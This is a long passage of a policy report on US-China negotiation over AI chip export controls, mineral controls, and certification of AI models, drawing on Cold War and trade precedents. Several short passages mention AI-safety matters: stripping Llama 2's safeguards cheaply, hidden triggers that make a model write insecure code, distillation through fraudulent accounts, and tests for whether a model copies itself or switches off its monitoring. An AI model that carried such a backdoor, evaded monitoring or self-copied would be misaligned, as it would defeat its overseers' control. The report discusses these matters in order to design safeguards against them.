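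Companies could get around the limit in at least two ways. Computing power used only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank videos or products for users, is exempt if the supplier reports it. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* notes that DayOne, which runs the two largest sites for Chinese tenants in the Malaysian state of Johor, earns 69 per cent of its revenue from one company, probably ByteDance. An inspector would struggle to tell whether a chip was ranking videos or training a model. The rule also does not cover data centres in the United States, so ByteDance could rent computing power in Virginia, although ChinaTalk expects BIS to address this.

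The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, and that the bill has not become law. A court might therefore strike down part of the rule. If Chinese negotiators had already made a concession to have that part relaxed, they would have gained nothing from the concession.

ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips provide about a fifth of China's computing power, and about a third of what its companies can use to train the most advanced models, or 1.2 million H100-equivalents. It calculates that for each additional tenth of this rented supply the rule stops, China's growth in frontier computing power would be delayed by a little over a month as of the end of 2028. At that rate, the six-month delay in the article's title would require stopping roughly half of the rented supply. ChinaTalk supports the rule and calls its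 numbers illustrative. In April it estimated the rented share at over a third, so the true figure could well differ from both estimates.

### China's mineral controls and the H200s nobody ordered

China's controls on minerals increasingly resemble American controls on chips. In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. On 29 September BIS introduced the "Affiliates Rule", which extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms at least half owned by them. Ten days later China announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the value. It would also review any use of the minerals in making advanced chips case by case.

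Trump and Xi ended this round in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. According to Squire Patton Boggs (2025), the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year, and China suspended its October controls worldwide and promised general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite. BIS (2025) set the American suspension to end on 9 November 2026 unless extended. The wider trade truce now runs only until about 10 January, five weeks before the deadline for data centres with Chinese customers.

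These exchanges work only if each side wants what the other offers, and China has shown little interest in American chips for use inside the country. The clearest sign is the small number of H200 orders that Bessent described. Beijing has discouraged companies from relying on American chips, partly to give Huawei a market and partly because Washington could stop supplies again. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "back doors" in the H20, a weaker chip made for China. Nvidia denied that the chip had any.

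Chinese companies may still need more chips despite the few orders. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to buy 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to ChinaTalk, and BIS returned every application without acting on it. Because they wanted so many H200s abroad, the chip's age cannot explain the weak demand in China. More likely, Beijing would rather domestic data centres not depend on Nvidia but can tolerate that dependence abroad.

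Beijing therefore values a licence to sell H200s in China less than American politicians often assume, while Chinese companies place more value on a licence to rent or install chips in Johor. American negotiators who want rare-earth magnets in return for chips would do better to offer the Johor licence.

### Reviews and notice

The proposed Board of Technology Stability would review export controls regularly, but a joint body could help with much more. Each step would require both governments to give something up.

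| Step | What Washington gives up | What Beijing gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Technical review of thresholds | Privacy about how it chose some numbers | Data on how Chinese companies use foreign chips |
| Advance notice of new controls | Surprise | Surprise, including over minerals |
| Assurances of civilian use | The option of refusing every large Chinese customer | Control over who visits its data centres |
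| Licences for trusted companies | A decision on each shipment | The power to delay individual mineral shipments |
| Matched steps on chips and minerals | Some computing power | Some leverage from shortages |

The United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in Paris in 1949 to decide which goods their companies could not sell to the Soviet bloc. It eventually had 17 members, worked without a treaty, and needed unanimous agreement to change its lists or approve an exception. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the members could not agree on new limits for computers, so they kept the 1976 limits until 1984, by which time some ordinary personal computers exceeded them. Exporters lost sales of machines that Moscow could have bought elsewhere. CoCom then began reviewing part of its list each year.

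A joint body could review the 12 million limit every six months in a similar way. Technical staff could start with questions that have factual answers, such as whether several customers count together, when two sites are linked and what a recommender system is. They could also calculate how many chips of each new generation fit below the limit. BIS is taking public comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, so it could settle these questions early even without a joint body. Washington would certainly keep the political decision of whether the limit should be 12 million or 120 million.

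The two governments have tried advance notice before. In August 2023 the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, and her Chinese counterpart, Wang Wentao, agreed to exchange information about the enforcement of export controls. Raimondo said she would not negotiate over national security. That autumn, Reuters reported, American officials warned Beijing to expect new chip rules in October, hoping to keep relations steady. China still criticised the rules when they came, but Biden and Xi met near San Francisco a month later.

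The main argument against notice is that companies will stock up. On 12 November 2026, four days before the rental rule appeared, Reuters reported that Chinese AI companies were trying to secure capacity in overseas data centres, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). They had learned about the rule from leaks. Official notice would hardly have been worse for secrecy, and it could have included a cut-off date. If BIS told the joint body on 1 March that it would publish a rule on 1 April covering every contract signed after 1 March, companies would gain nothing by hurrying, and Beijing would have a month to ask questions before deciding whether to restrict magnets.

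China would have to give the same notice. If it had warned Washington before announcing its rare-earth controls in October 2025, American manufacturers could have stocked up too, so the cut-off date matters as much to Beijing as to Washington. Either government could keep the right to act at once against a specific buyer, such as a front company for an army, because notice would only help that buyer evade the restrictions.

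### Civilian use and the Iranian procurement channel

A buyer's assurance that it will use chips for civilian purposes, such as medical research, and not for weapons is worth little without visits to check. In October 2022 BIS warned that it could tighten restrictions on companies if their government prevented American officials from checking how they used imported goods. China's Commerce Ministry then allowed more checks, and in December BIS removed 25 Chinese organisations from its list of buyers it could not verify. However, these checks concerned conventional goods, whose use is easier to see than a chip's.

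The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran shows how a joint body could handle such requests. The deal let Iran import equipment that could serve either a civilian industry or a nuclear weapons programme, but only through a "procurement channel". A country that wanted to export such an item sent the UN Security Council a description of the item, its buyer and its intended use. A working group then examined the request. Its members were Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United States, the European Union and Iran itself.

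The working group had 20 working days to review a request, or 30 if a member asked for more time. A request passed if nobody objected. If somebody did, two members could send it to a higher committee, which decided by consensus within ten working days. The Security Council then had five working days to reject an approved request. Exporters had to obtain the right to check where some of the goods went, and international inspectors could check the most sensitive ones.

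By the middle of 2018, about two and a half years after the channel opened, governments had submitted around 37 requests and the channel had approved about 24. Members rejected a few, and exporters withdrew others. The working group could therefore both approve and reject requests, even with Iran present. But it handled only about one request a month. Banks and suppliers feared American penalties for doing any business with Iran, and interest faded further after Washington left the deal and restored its sanctions.

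ChinaTalk reports that BIS expects about 100 additional chip applications a year from the new rule alone, seven times the rate in Iran. These would also be harder to judge, because a chip can be switched to a different use in seconds, unlike a vacuum pump in a factory. A US–China body could still copy the Iranian deadlines, with BIS promising to answer each application for a data centre within 30 working days and to give a reason if it refused. ByteDance and Alibaba would then at least have known which condition they had failed to meet. Washington would not accept the Iranian rule that silence means approval, and it should not have to. If BIS missed the deadline, the application could go to the body's political leaders instead.

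### Licences for trusted companies

Most of those applications would come from a few companies, so it makes sense to examine each company once instead of every shipment. BIS already has a "validated end-user" programme for this, which it has kept, according to National Law Review. The new rule abolishes only a special version for data centres. For the United Arab Emirates, BIS lists approved recipients that can import advanced chips without a separate licence.

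A trusted Chinese company might have to keep civilian and military customers apart, report its chip use each month, admit visitors at short notice and accept location checks on its chips. The location checks would be the hardest condition for the Chinese government to accept, since an American proposal to track chips helped turn China's regulator against the H20. The government might object less to tracking in a rented data centre in Singapore than in one near Beijing.

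China could put American buyers of magnets on an equivalent list. The general licences it promised at Busan are a start, but American manufacturers and Chinese laboratories both need to know how long their licences will last. In 2025 BIS announced that the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix would lose their trusted status for plants in China, after years of investment that relied on it. A joint body could fix the length of each licence, perhaps at two years, and require six months' notice before a government ended one for any reason other than a violation.

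### Matched steps and the chip agreement with Japan

The Busan exchange was a matched step, in which each government relaxed a control because the other did. But chips and minerals are hard to match fairly, because a chip that arrives in China keeps working for years, even if China stops exporting magnets the following week, while American factories need new magnets every month.

Rented computing power is a better match because both governments can stop deliveries. For example, BIS could license the rental of 10,000 H100s to a group of trusted Chinese companies for three months, while China guaranteed an agreed quantity of magnets for the same period. The rented chips would total 158 million aggregate TPP, about 13 times the current licensing threshold. At 40 per cent of peak speed, they could perform about 3 × 10^25 operations in that time, a third of the number in the training run considered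 earlier. If the magnets stopped after five weeks, the cloud company would end the rentals, and the Chinese companies would keep only the work they had finished. The governments could renew the exchange every quarter and adjust the amounts.

Negotiators might want to set a purchase target instead, such as a number of H200s that China would buy each year. The United States tried something similar with Japan. In the 1980s Japanese companies sold memory chips abroad so cheaply that most American producers stopped making them. Foreign companies held about a tenth of Japan's chip market. Under the US–Japan Semiconductor Agreement of September 1986, Japan agreed to stop its companies from selling below cost and to help foreign chipmakers sell in Japan. In a confidential letter, it also recognised that the American industry expected the foreign share to rise to slightly above 20 per cent within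 five years.

American officials took the 20 per cent as a promise, though Japanese officials regarded it only as a hope. After six months the foreign share had barely moved, and the Americans found Japanese chips still selling below cost in other countries. In April 1987 President Reagan imposed tariffs of 100 per cent on $300 million worth of Japanese goods, including computers, televisions and power tools. Later that year he lifted the tariffs on $135 million worth of goods, once the below-cost sales in other countries had stopped. The rest, imposed over the lack of progress on market share, stayed until a new agreement in 1991 stated the target openly. The foreign share passed 20 per cent at the end of 1992.

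The market eventually reached the target. The target was easy to measure, and Japanese electronics companies had time to choose foreign suppliers and design their chips into new products. But the agreement's minimum prices made memory more expensive for American computer companies and gave Samsung a chance to expand. Other countries also bore some of the costs. In 1988, after a European complaint, a trade panel ruled that Japan's control over the prices of its exports to other countries broke international trade rules.

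Japan also depended on the United States for its defence, and China does not. Under a target for H200s, Beijing would have to order its companies to buy a product it has been telling them to avoid. If sales fell short, Washington would have to decide whether China had broken its promise or its companies did not want the chips. Washington already faces that question over farm goods, where Chinese purchases are well below the promised amount. Matched quantities over three months would be less ambitious, but both governments would know within weeks whether the other had delivered.

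### Whether China should have a voice

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives committee on China, welcomed the November rule by saying that America's best AI chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). On that view, consulting China about the rule makes no sense, because China is the country it is meant to restrict.

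The objection is strong where consultation would reveal sensitive information. If American experts explained which military uses worried them most, China would learn where the United States felt vulnerable. Talks about enforcement would be worse, because they could reveal details of open investigations. BIS and the Justice Department, for example, are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, passed any to China. Megaspeed denies doing so. Chinese officials should not hear about such a case from an American colleague on a joint board.

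It is weaker for the rules themselves, because they are public. Nvidia read the limits and designed the H800 to stay below them, without needing secret talks. Chinese companies, like anyone else, can also send BIS comments on the November rule. Beijing already influences American controls by withholding minerals, as it did before Busan. A joint body would give Beijing an earlier and less damaging way to object, but no vote on what the United States refuses to sell.

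China may be the more reluctant participant. If its officials help to define a "linked data centre", they would seem to accept Washington's right to decide what a Chinese company rents in Malaysia. The agreement could state that taking part in a technical review does not mean accepting the controls, and American rare-earth experts could join reviews of China's minerals list on the same terms. Iran was in a similar position with the procurement channel and took part because it wanted the goods.

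### Countries that host the chips and make the machines

Much of this trade takes place in countries that take no part in any of the talks. Epoch AI tracks overseas computing sites with links to Chinese tenants, and ChinaTalk finds that three sites in Johor, Malaysia, hold about 94 per cent of the computing power at those sites. Malaysia has therefore built an industry that relies on chips Washington controls and customers it now wants to restrict. Before the rule existed, Oracle cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after American officials expressed concern.

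The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department may impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, and may blacklist companies. It also reports that Malaysia will require data centres to disclose how many AI chips they import and how much power they use. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that the Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list of five, in consultation with the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Norway and South Africa appeared in an early press account of the list, but not in reports of the final rule.

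Host countries could offer a joint body customs and electricity records that neither rival can demand. A working group could include Malaysia, Singapore and other large hosts when it discusses linked data centres or customer checks. In return for their records, the hosts could ask for notice of new rules and a fixed period to replace lost customers. Washington would need to give them a reason to cooperate beyond the threat of penalties. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that BIS already applies a presumption of approval to licences for the United Arab Emirates, but not to those for the five newly listed countries.

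Countries that make chipmaking machines have more power than the hosts. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, and Japanese companies supply many of the other tools in a chip factory. The Dutch and Japanese governments restricted some of these exports in 2023, after months of American pressure. China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024, so controls that protect an American lead are costly for the Netherlands.

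CoCom's worst scandal arose when a supplier country did not enforce the rules. From 1982 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba, shipped large computer-controlled milling machines to a shipyard in Leningrad, with controllers supplied by the Norwegian state company Kongsberg. CoCom's rules forbade the sale because the machines could shape submarine propellers precisely enough to make them quieter. Toshiba Machine described the machines on its licence application as a simpler model.

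CoCom did not learn of the sale until December 1985, when a former employee of the trading company that had arranged it wrote to the committee. CoCom had no inspectors and could only ask Japan to investigate. Japanese officials questioned Toshiba Machine and accepted its denial. The truth came out in 1987, after the United States pressed both governments with more evidence. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned, members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio outside the Capitol, and in 1988 Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine for three years. Experts still disagree about how much damage the sale did, because Soviet submarines had begun getting quieter before the machines arrived.

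An applicant could give a false description on a form just as easily today, and a data centre's customers can change more often than a shipyard's equipment. Licences should therefore let the exporting country check the goods on site after delivery, as the Iranian channel did. They should also protect employees who report false applications, since the one in the Toshiba case was discovered only after an employee reported it.

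Disputes between the United States and China can also hurt supplier countries. On 30 September 2025, a day after BIS introduced the Affiliates Rule, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, citing concerns about how the company was being run. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and European carmakers began to run short of cheap chips. The Dutch government suspended its order in November, after talks with Beijing. More recently, the Taiwanese foundry TSMC and South Korea's Samsung have paused shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi while they work out what the November rule allows, according to a Financial Times report cited by ChinaTalk.

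The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could join a supplier group that the joint body must consult before changing any control that depends on their companies. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, but it is harder to include because Beijing will not join a body that treats Taiwan as a state. China and Taiwan both already belong to the World Trade Organization, where Taiwan is a "separate customs territory", and to the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, where it is "Chinese Taipei". Beijing might accept Taiwan's participation under one of those names.

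## Admitting AI models and services to each other's markets

AI models, unlike chips, can cross borders without passing through customs. An American company can download a Chinese open-weight model in an afternoon, and Chinese engineers reach American closed models through accounts on foreign servers. The United States and China have no shared way to decide which models are safe to admit, and in 2026 each adopted more measures to keep out the other's models.

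### American restrictions

The US Department of Homeland Security has ordered civilian federal agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove any they already use. The order is dated 24 July 2026, but the department did not publish it until October. The order also covers other companies' software built on DeepSeek's models, according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026). Private businesses can still use DeepSeek.

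The department's main concern was that DeepSeek stores users' data on servers in China, where the government can demand it. An agency that ran the downloaded model on its own isolated computers would avoid this risk, but the order covers that use too. The department also said the models themselves might contain malware, though the research it cited was about DeepSeek's iPhone app (TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*).

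Other restrictions depend on the buyer. The Department of Defense's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) requires military buyers to treat Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, as a Chinese military company for nearly all purposes. New York, Tennessee and Virginia restrict government employees' use of DeepSeek. The United States still had no general ban on Chinese open-weight models by mid-October, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026). But MacCarthy's *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (2026) reports that Triolo has listed several legal routes to a wider ban. One would ban the models only from critical infrastructure and other high-risk uses, which could include hospitals.

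Washington can also cut off access to American models. In June, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company switched both models off for every customer (DiMolfetta, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*, 2026). It may have done so because it could not quickly sort its users by nationality. MacCarthy argues that other countries will now be reluctant to give up Chinese models because American ones might suddenly become unavailable.

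### Chinese restrictions

China has not approved any American model for use in the country. A technical standard published in 2024 requires a company to prepare at least 2,000 test questions for the security assessment of a public AI service. The questions must cover 31 risks, from discrimination to content that undermines "core socialist values". At least 90 per cent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a set of harmless ones. An American company could probably train a model to pass, but it would face outrage at home for building in Chinese censorship.

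The standard also requires anyone who builds a public service on another company's model to use a registered model. American products sold in China therefore tend to contain Chinese models. Tesla, for example, announced in 2025 that the voice assistants in its Chinese cars would use models from DeepSeek and ByteDance.

The registration rules do not cover software that a company uses only internally, so they may leave room for American business products. But American developers officially refuse Chinese customers. Many Chinese researchers use the American models anyway through foreign proxies, and Beijing has tolerated this. MacCarthy reports that Beijing is becoming less tolerant and has told users to uninstall Anthropic's models because of security flaws that it says allow American surveillance.

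### How many American companies use Chinese models

Reliable figures are scarce. Commentators often quote one from OpenRouter, which sells developers access to many models through one account. Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use there, according to the analyst Paul Kedrosky, whom MacCarthy cites. But OpenRouter's customers choose among many models and are probably more likely than the average company to pick a cheap Chinese one. Many of them are outside the United States.

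An independent study by researchers from MIT, Hugging Face and other institutions found that Chinese developers accounted for about 17 per cent of worldwide downloads of open models in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American developers. Downloads are only weak evidence of use, since a company may download ten models to try them and use only one.

Known American users of Chinese AI models include the search company Perplexity, the legal software company Harvey, Airbnb and DoorDash. A ban would raise costs for some businesses, but nobody knows how many. The US Census Bureau already asks companies whether they use AI, and could find out by adding a question about which models they use.

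### Copying by training on outputs

The main American complaint about Chinese developers is distillation, which means training a model on a rival's outputs. Answers that show the rival model's reasoning are especially useful for this, because the new model can learn the steps as well as the result. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of exchanging more than 16 million messages with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

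In their September advisory, the American agencies named those three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). In October Anthropic added defences, including a feature that stops users from altering a conversation's history to extract the model's reasoning.

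A neutral secretariat could help to establish whether one company's model was trained on another's outputs. Suppose an American company gives suspicious accounts unusual but harmless answers to 20 questions, and the secretariat later puts the same questions to a new Chinese model. If each answer had a 1 per cent chance of matching by coincidence, five or more would match by chance in fewer than two cases in a million. That many matches would be strong evidence that the American company's answers had reached the Chinese model's training data. It would not show who had taken them, because another user might have posted the answers online.

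A safety certificate should not depend on whether a model was copied. A copied model may be safe to use, and Beijing would see a certificate that also protected American companies' intellectual property as a trade barrier.

### How a certificate would work

MacCarthy proposes that a neutral technical body write common standards for the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. Authorised auditors would test every model against these standards before release, whether it was American or Chinese, open or closed. Companies that distribute models, such as cloud providers and Hugging Face, would have to confirm that a foreign open-weight model had passed before hosting it. China could adopt a similar system or use the American one.

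The proposal is only a sketch, but a working version could have these steps:

1. Engineers from both countries agree on the tests and pass marks. A cyber test might ask the model to break into a practice network, a biological test might measure how much it helps a novice, and a test for loss of control might check whether it tries to copy itself or switch off its monitoring.
2. Both governments approve each testing laboratory, and either can reject one.
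3. The developer pays a fixed fee into a common fund, and the secretariat assigns a laboratory at random.
4. A model that passes gets a certificate with its digital fingerprint, the version of the tests and an expiry date.
5. Hosts check the fingerprint and carry only certified models. Small models are exempt, since otherwise millions of harmless ones would need testing.

The payment rule matters because a laboratory that depends on a developer for business has a reason to please it. In an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned pollution auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely than other auditors to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit.

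A common pass mark could embarrass Washington, because Mythos would probably fail a cyber test that a weaker Chinese model passed. The scheme would therefore need a restricted certificate for models available only to approved users, a limit the United States already places on Mythos 5. Open-weight models could not qualify, because their developers cannot control who downloads them.

Beijing would also want something in return for its cooperation. The certificate could replace the technical security parts of China's assessment, but not the test of political content, which has no American equivalent. American companies could start by offering business software that the public does not use. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep Chinese access to American models off the agenda of the risk talks entirely, so the governments would have to negotiate certificates separately.

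### Models that change after the test

Open-weight models complicate the scheme because anyone who has the parameters can alter them. In 2023 researchers removed most of the safeguards from a version of Meta's Llama 2 using a single graphics processor and less than $200. The laboratory should therefore test an open-weight model twice, once as the developer publishes it and once after trying to remove its safeguards, to see what the model can do when it no longer refuses requests.

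Developers can make a model safer by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. In a 2025 experiment, the research group EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute filtered out texts about biological threats. The model still lacked most of that knowledge after further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. But it could use dangerous information supplied in a question, so an agent that searches the internet might still be a threat.

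Even harmless changes, such as retraining a certified model on a company's own documents or compressing it to run on a cheaper computer, mean that the fingerprint no longer matches. Requiring a full new test each time would remove much of the advantage of open models. The laboratory could instead approve common changes in advance and, for larger changes, repeat only the tests whose results might be affected.

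Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints. The same is true of certificates. A large cloud company can refuse to run an uncertified model for its customers, but it cannot stop a criminal from running a private copy. The scheme would therefore help cautious buyers much more than it would hinder determined attackers.

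A developer could also hide a trigger in a model, such as a phrase that makes it write insecure code. The laboratory can search for triggers, but researchers cannot yet read a model's billions of parameters the way an engineer reads ordinary software.

### Britain's test centre for Huawei

Britain has tried something similar with Chinese telephone equipment. In 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the British government. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, who had British security clearance. They examined the source code of equipment that Huawei sold to British phone companies.

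In 2013 a parliamentary committee criticised the arrangement because Huawei's employees were in effect policing their own company. The government gave the intelligence agency GCHQ more say over senior appointments, and in 2014 it created an oversight board with a GCHQ official as chairman and a Huawei executive as deputy. Other members came from government departments and phone companies. Outside auditors checked each year that the centre was independent of Huawei's headquarters.

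The centre criticised the company that funded it. In 2019 the board reported serious faults in how Huawei wrote software. One product contained 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a common security program, so it was hard to be sure that engineers had repaired every copy. The centre also struggled to confirm that the code it examined was the code running in British networks. The board could offer only "limited assurance" that the equipment's risks were manageable. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects.

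In January 2020 Britain allowed Huawei a limited share of its 5G networks, outside their most sensitive parts. The United States tightened its export controls in May, which cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology. British officials concluded that they could not assure the security of equipment redesigned around other chips. In July the government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of the year and gave phone companies until the end of 2027 to remove the Huawei equipment already in their 5G networks.

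Good test results would probably not have stopped Britain from excluding Huawei. The centre could examine existing equipment but not future products with unknown chips, and it could not remove American pressure on Britain or the fear of what Beijing might order Huawei to do.

An open-weight model avoids two of these difficulties. The buyer can check in minutes that its file matches the tested one, and can keep using that version without accepting updates from China. But testers of a model lack the readable source code that the evaluators in Banbury had.

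### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes certifying countries instead of companies or models. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards and check whether each country had put them into law and could enforce them. National regulators would regulate the companies, and a country that lacked the staff to monitor its companies could ask the organization to do it.

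To qualify, a country might have to license:

- each model that takes more than a set amount of computing to train, for example 10^24 operations
- companies that train models using large amounts of computing power, which would have to show that their systems are secure
- data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, which could serve only licensed companies and projects

Certified countries would enforce the standards through trade. They would refuse products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips and other inputs. In the strongest version, a country would have to write these restrictions into its own law to be certified. Governments usually have to agree to punish a violator, and each hopes that another will take on the burden. Here the punishment would be automatic, and governments would have to act together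 to avoid it. But if one large market left, others might follow.

The proposal draws partly on civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets safety standards and audits countries, and the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar the airlines of a country that falls short. China recognises foreign flight crews' licences only if they meet the same international standards. The proposal also draws on the International Maritime Organization, which does similar work for shipping, and on the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' controls on money laundering and puts weak performers on a black or grey list.

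The main attraction for the United States and China is that each country's regulator would examine its own laboratories, so the organisation would not need access to their most sensitive methods. Trager and colleagues also suggest reserving board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for those most advanced in nuclear technology.

But the United States would not qualify today. Trump's executive order of 2 June explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing of models, as Gold reported in *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models* (2026). China has a regulator that can refuse a model, but American officials would have to trust it to test Chinese companies honestly.

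The import rule would also be hard to apply now. It covers AI used to develop a product, so a car might need a certificate because an engineer used a chatbot to write its brake software. Limiting the rule to products that contain a model, or depend on one to work, would make it more practical.

A bilateral arrangement could begin with mutual recognition of approvals for AI models and services. In 2017 American and Chinese aviation regulators agreed on procedures for accepting each other's approvals of aircraft. But such an agreement does not force either regulator to accept the other's judgement, and China's C919 airliner entered service in 2023 without American certification.

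### A referee inside the product

In his September 2025 column *The One Danger That Should Unite the U.S. and China*, Thomas Friedman of The New York Times imagines a Chinese artificial hip that uses AI to learn how its owner moves. He would refuse the implant unless both countries had agreed on how such devices must behave. He warns that without such trust, the two countries may end up selling each other little more than soybeans and soy sauce.

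Craig Mundie, a former head of research and strategy at Microsoft, proposed this remedy. He believes that people are too slow to supervise AI, so another AI system must do it. Every AI product the two countries build would contain a "trust adjudicator", which would check each action before the product carried it out. The adjudicator would first apply the written laws of the country concerned. Where no law applied, it would use widely shared principles such as honesty and respect for life.

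Mundie and colleagues tried to teach a language model such principles with 200 fables from two countries. He told Friedman that the small experiment showed promise, but the column gives no results. By January 2026 the work had become part of a research initiative at Stanford University, according to the Internet Society's *Entering a New Era of Human Civilization* (2026).

Mundie wants Washington and Beijing to set up separate working groups on technology, on laws and regulations, and on bringing in other countries. Countries that wanted to trade or connect their AI systems with the participating countries would have to follow the participants' rules.

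In a hospital, the adjudicator could stop an assistant from sending patients' records abroad because American privacy law forbids it. It would have more trouble catching a wrong dose, a medical error that neither statutes nor fables are likely to help it detect. It would also interrupt the staff 20 times a day if it wrongly blocked one action in 10,000 and the hospital's software took 200,000 actions a day.

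Applying local law would reassure governments, but it would also require an American product in Shanghai to enforce Chinese censorship. Each government would also worry about who wrote the adjudicator, since a program that can stop any action would be an ideal back door. Joint engineers could publish the code to reduce that worry. The idea seems best suited to sealed devices such as the hip, because the user of an open-weight model could delete the adjudicator.

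### A Chinese model in an American hospital

Suppose a Chinese company publishes an open-weight model. An American software company adapts it to summarise patients' records, and a private hospital in Ohio wants to run it on its own server. Under the certificate scheme, the product would go through these checks:

| Stage | Who tests what | Who sees the results | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before publication | An approved laboratory tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, with and without safeguards | The developer and both governments' technical staff; the public sees only the certificate | The laboratory |
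| Hosting | The host compares the model's fingerprint with the certificate | Anyone can repeat the check | The host |
| Adaptation | The laboratory repeats the tests that the changes may affect and looks for unexpected outgoing connections | The software company and the hospital | The laboratory or the software company |
| Medical use | Doctors compare summaries with old records; the Food and Drug Administration reviews the product if it counts as a medical device | The hospital, and the regulator if it is involved | The hospital or the regulator |
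| National security | US agencies consider the developer's ownership and the risk of dependence | The agencies; the mediating body gets a short statement of reasons | The US government |

The safety certificate would not show whether the summaries were accurate. If doctors checked 3,000 summaries and found no missing drug allergies, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 1,000 summaries omitted an allergy. A hospital that produced 400 summaries a day might still miss an allergy every two or three days, so doctors would need to keep checking the original record. The estimate also holds only if the test records resemble future ones, and the check would not detect a hidden trigger that was absent from the test records.

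American rules already treat hospitals differently from one another. If DeepSeek had made the model, the order against DeepSeek would stop a veterans' hospital, which the federal government runs, from using the product. According to a 2020 rule in the Federal Register, such orders generally do not cover private systems but can apply to federal contractors and subcontractors. The Ohio hospital would therefore have to check its federal contracts even if it never sent data to China.

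The government should keep its right to refuse a certified model, but it could agree to give the mediating body a reason within 30 days. If the reason were a technical danger, the laboratory could test for it and the developer could try to correct the fault. If Washington did not want hospitals to depend on a Chinese supplier, testing would not resolve the objection. The hospital would then need time, perhaps a year, to replace the model. In most cases it could safely keep using the model during that time, because the copy on its own server would work even if the developer withdrew support.

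## Settling disputes and answering breaches

If Washington refused a certified Chinese model, Beijing might suspect protectionism and hold back minerals in return. The two governments have four main ways to stop such a dispute from spreading.

| Choice | What happens | Why a government would accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Private consultation | Officials explain and negotiate behind closed doors | It can correct a mistake without a public confession |
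| Expert fact-finding | Engineers answer an agreed factual question | It expects the facts to clear it, or can accept them without admitting blame |
| Binding ruling | Outside judges decide who is right | The stakes are limited, and it expects to bring complaints as well as answer them |
| Right to withdraw benefits | The injured side suspends something it has granted | It has the same right, and the agreement limits what the other side can suspend |

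Since binding rulings suit commercial claims better than security disputes, the two governments would have to rely mostly on the other three.

### What the Standing Consultative Commission settled

The Standing Consultative Commission dealt with complaints under the 1972 SALT I agreements, which limited American and Soviet missile launchers and missile defences. Each government appointed a commissioner, a deputy and advisers, who met in Geneva. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) contains testimony by the American commissioner, Robert Buchheim, and a former commissioner, Sidney Graybeal.

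Neither side could publish the proceedings of the US-Soviet Standing Consultative Commission unless both commissioners agreed. Graybeal said this let them discuss an ambiguous activity before outsiders called it a violation. But the US government told congressional committees about any specific understanding, and neither commissioner could veto a government's decision to publish. Still, the minutes of one session, in the CIA's *US/USSR Standing Consultative Commission* (1974), stayed secret until 2003.

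By 1979 the United States had raised eight questions, four of which Graybeal considered important. He thought only one of the Soviet complaints was legitimate. These five ended as follows:

| Question | Raised by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Did new Soviet silos hold extra missiles? | US | Moscow said they were launch-control posts, and later intelligence convinced Washington |
| Was a Soviet air-defence radar taking part in missile-defence tests? | US | Moscow denied it, but the suspicious activity stopped |
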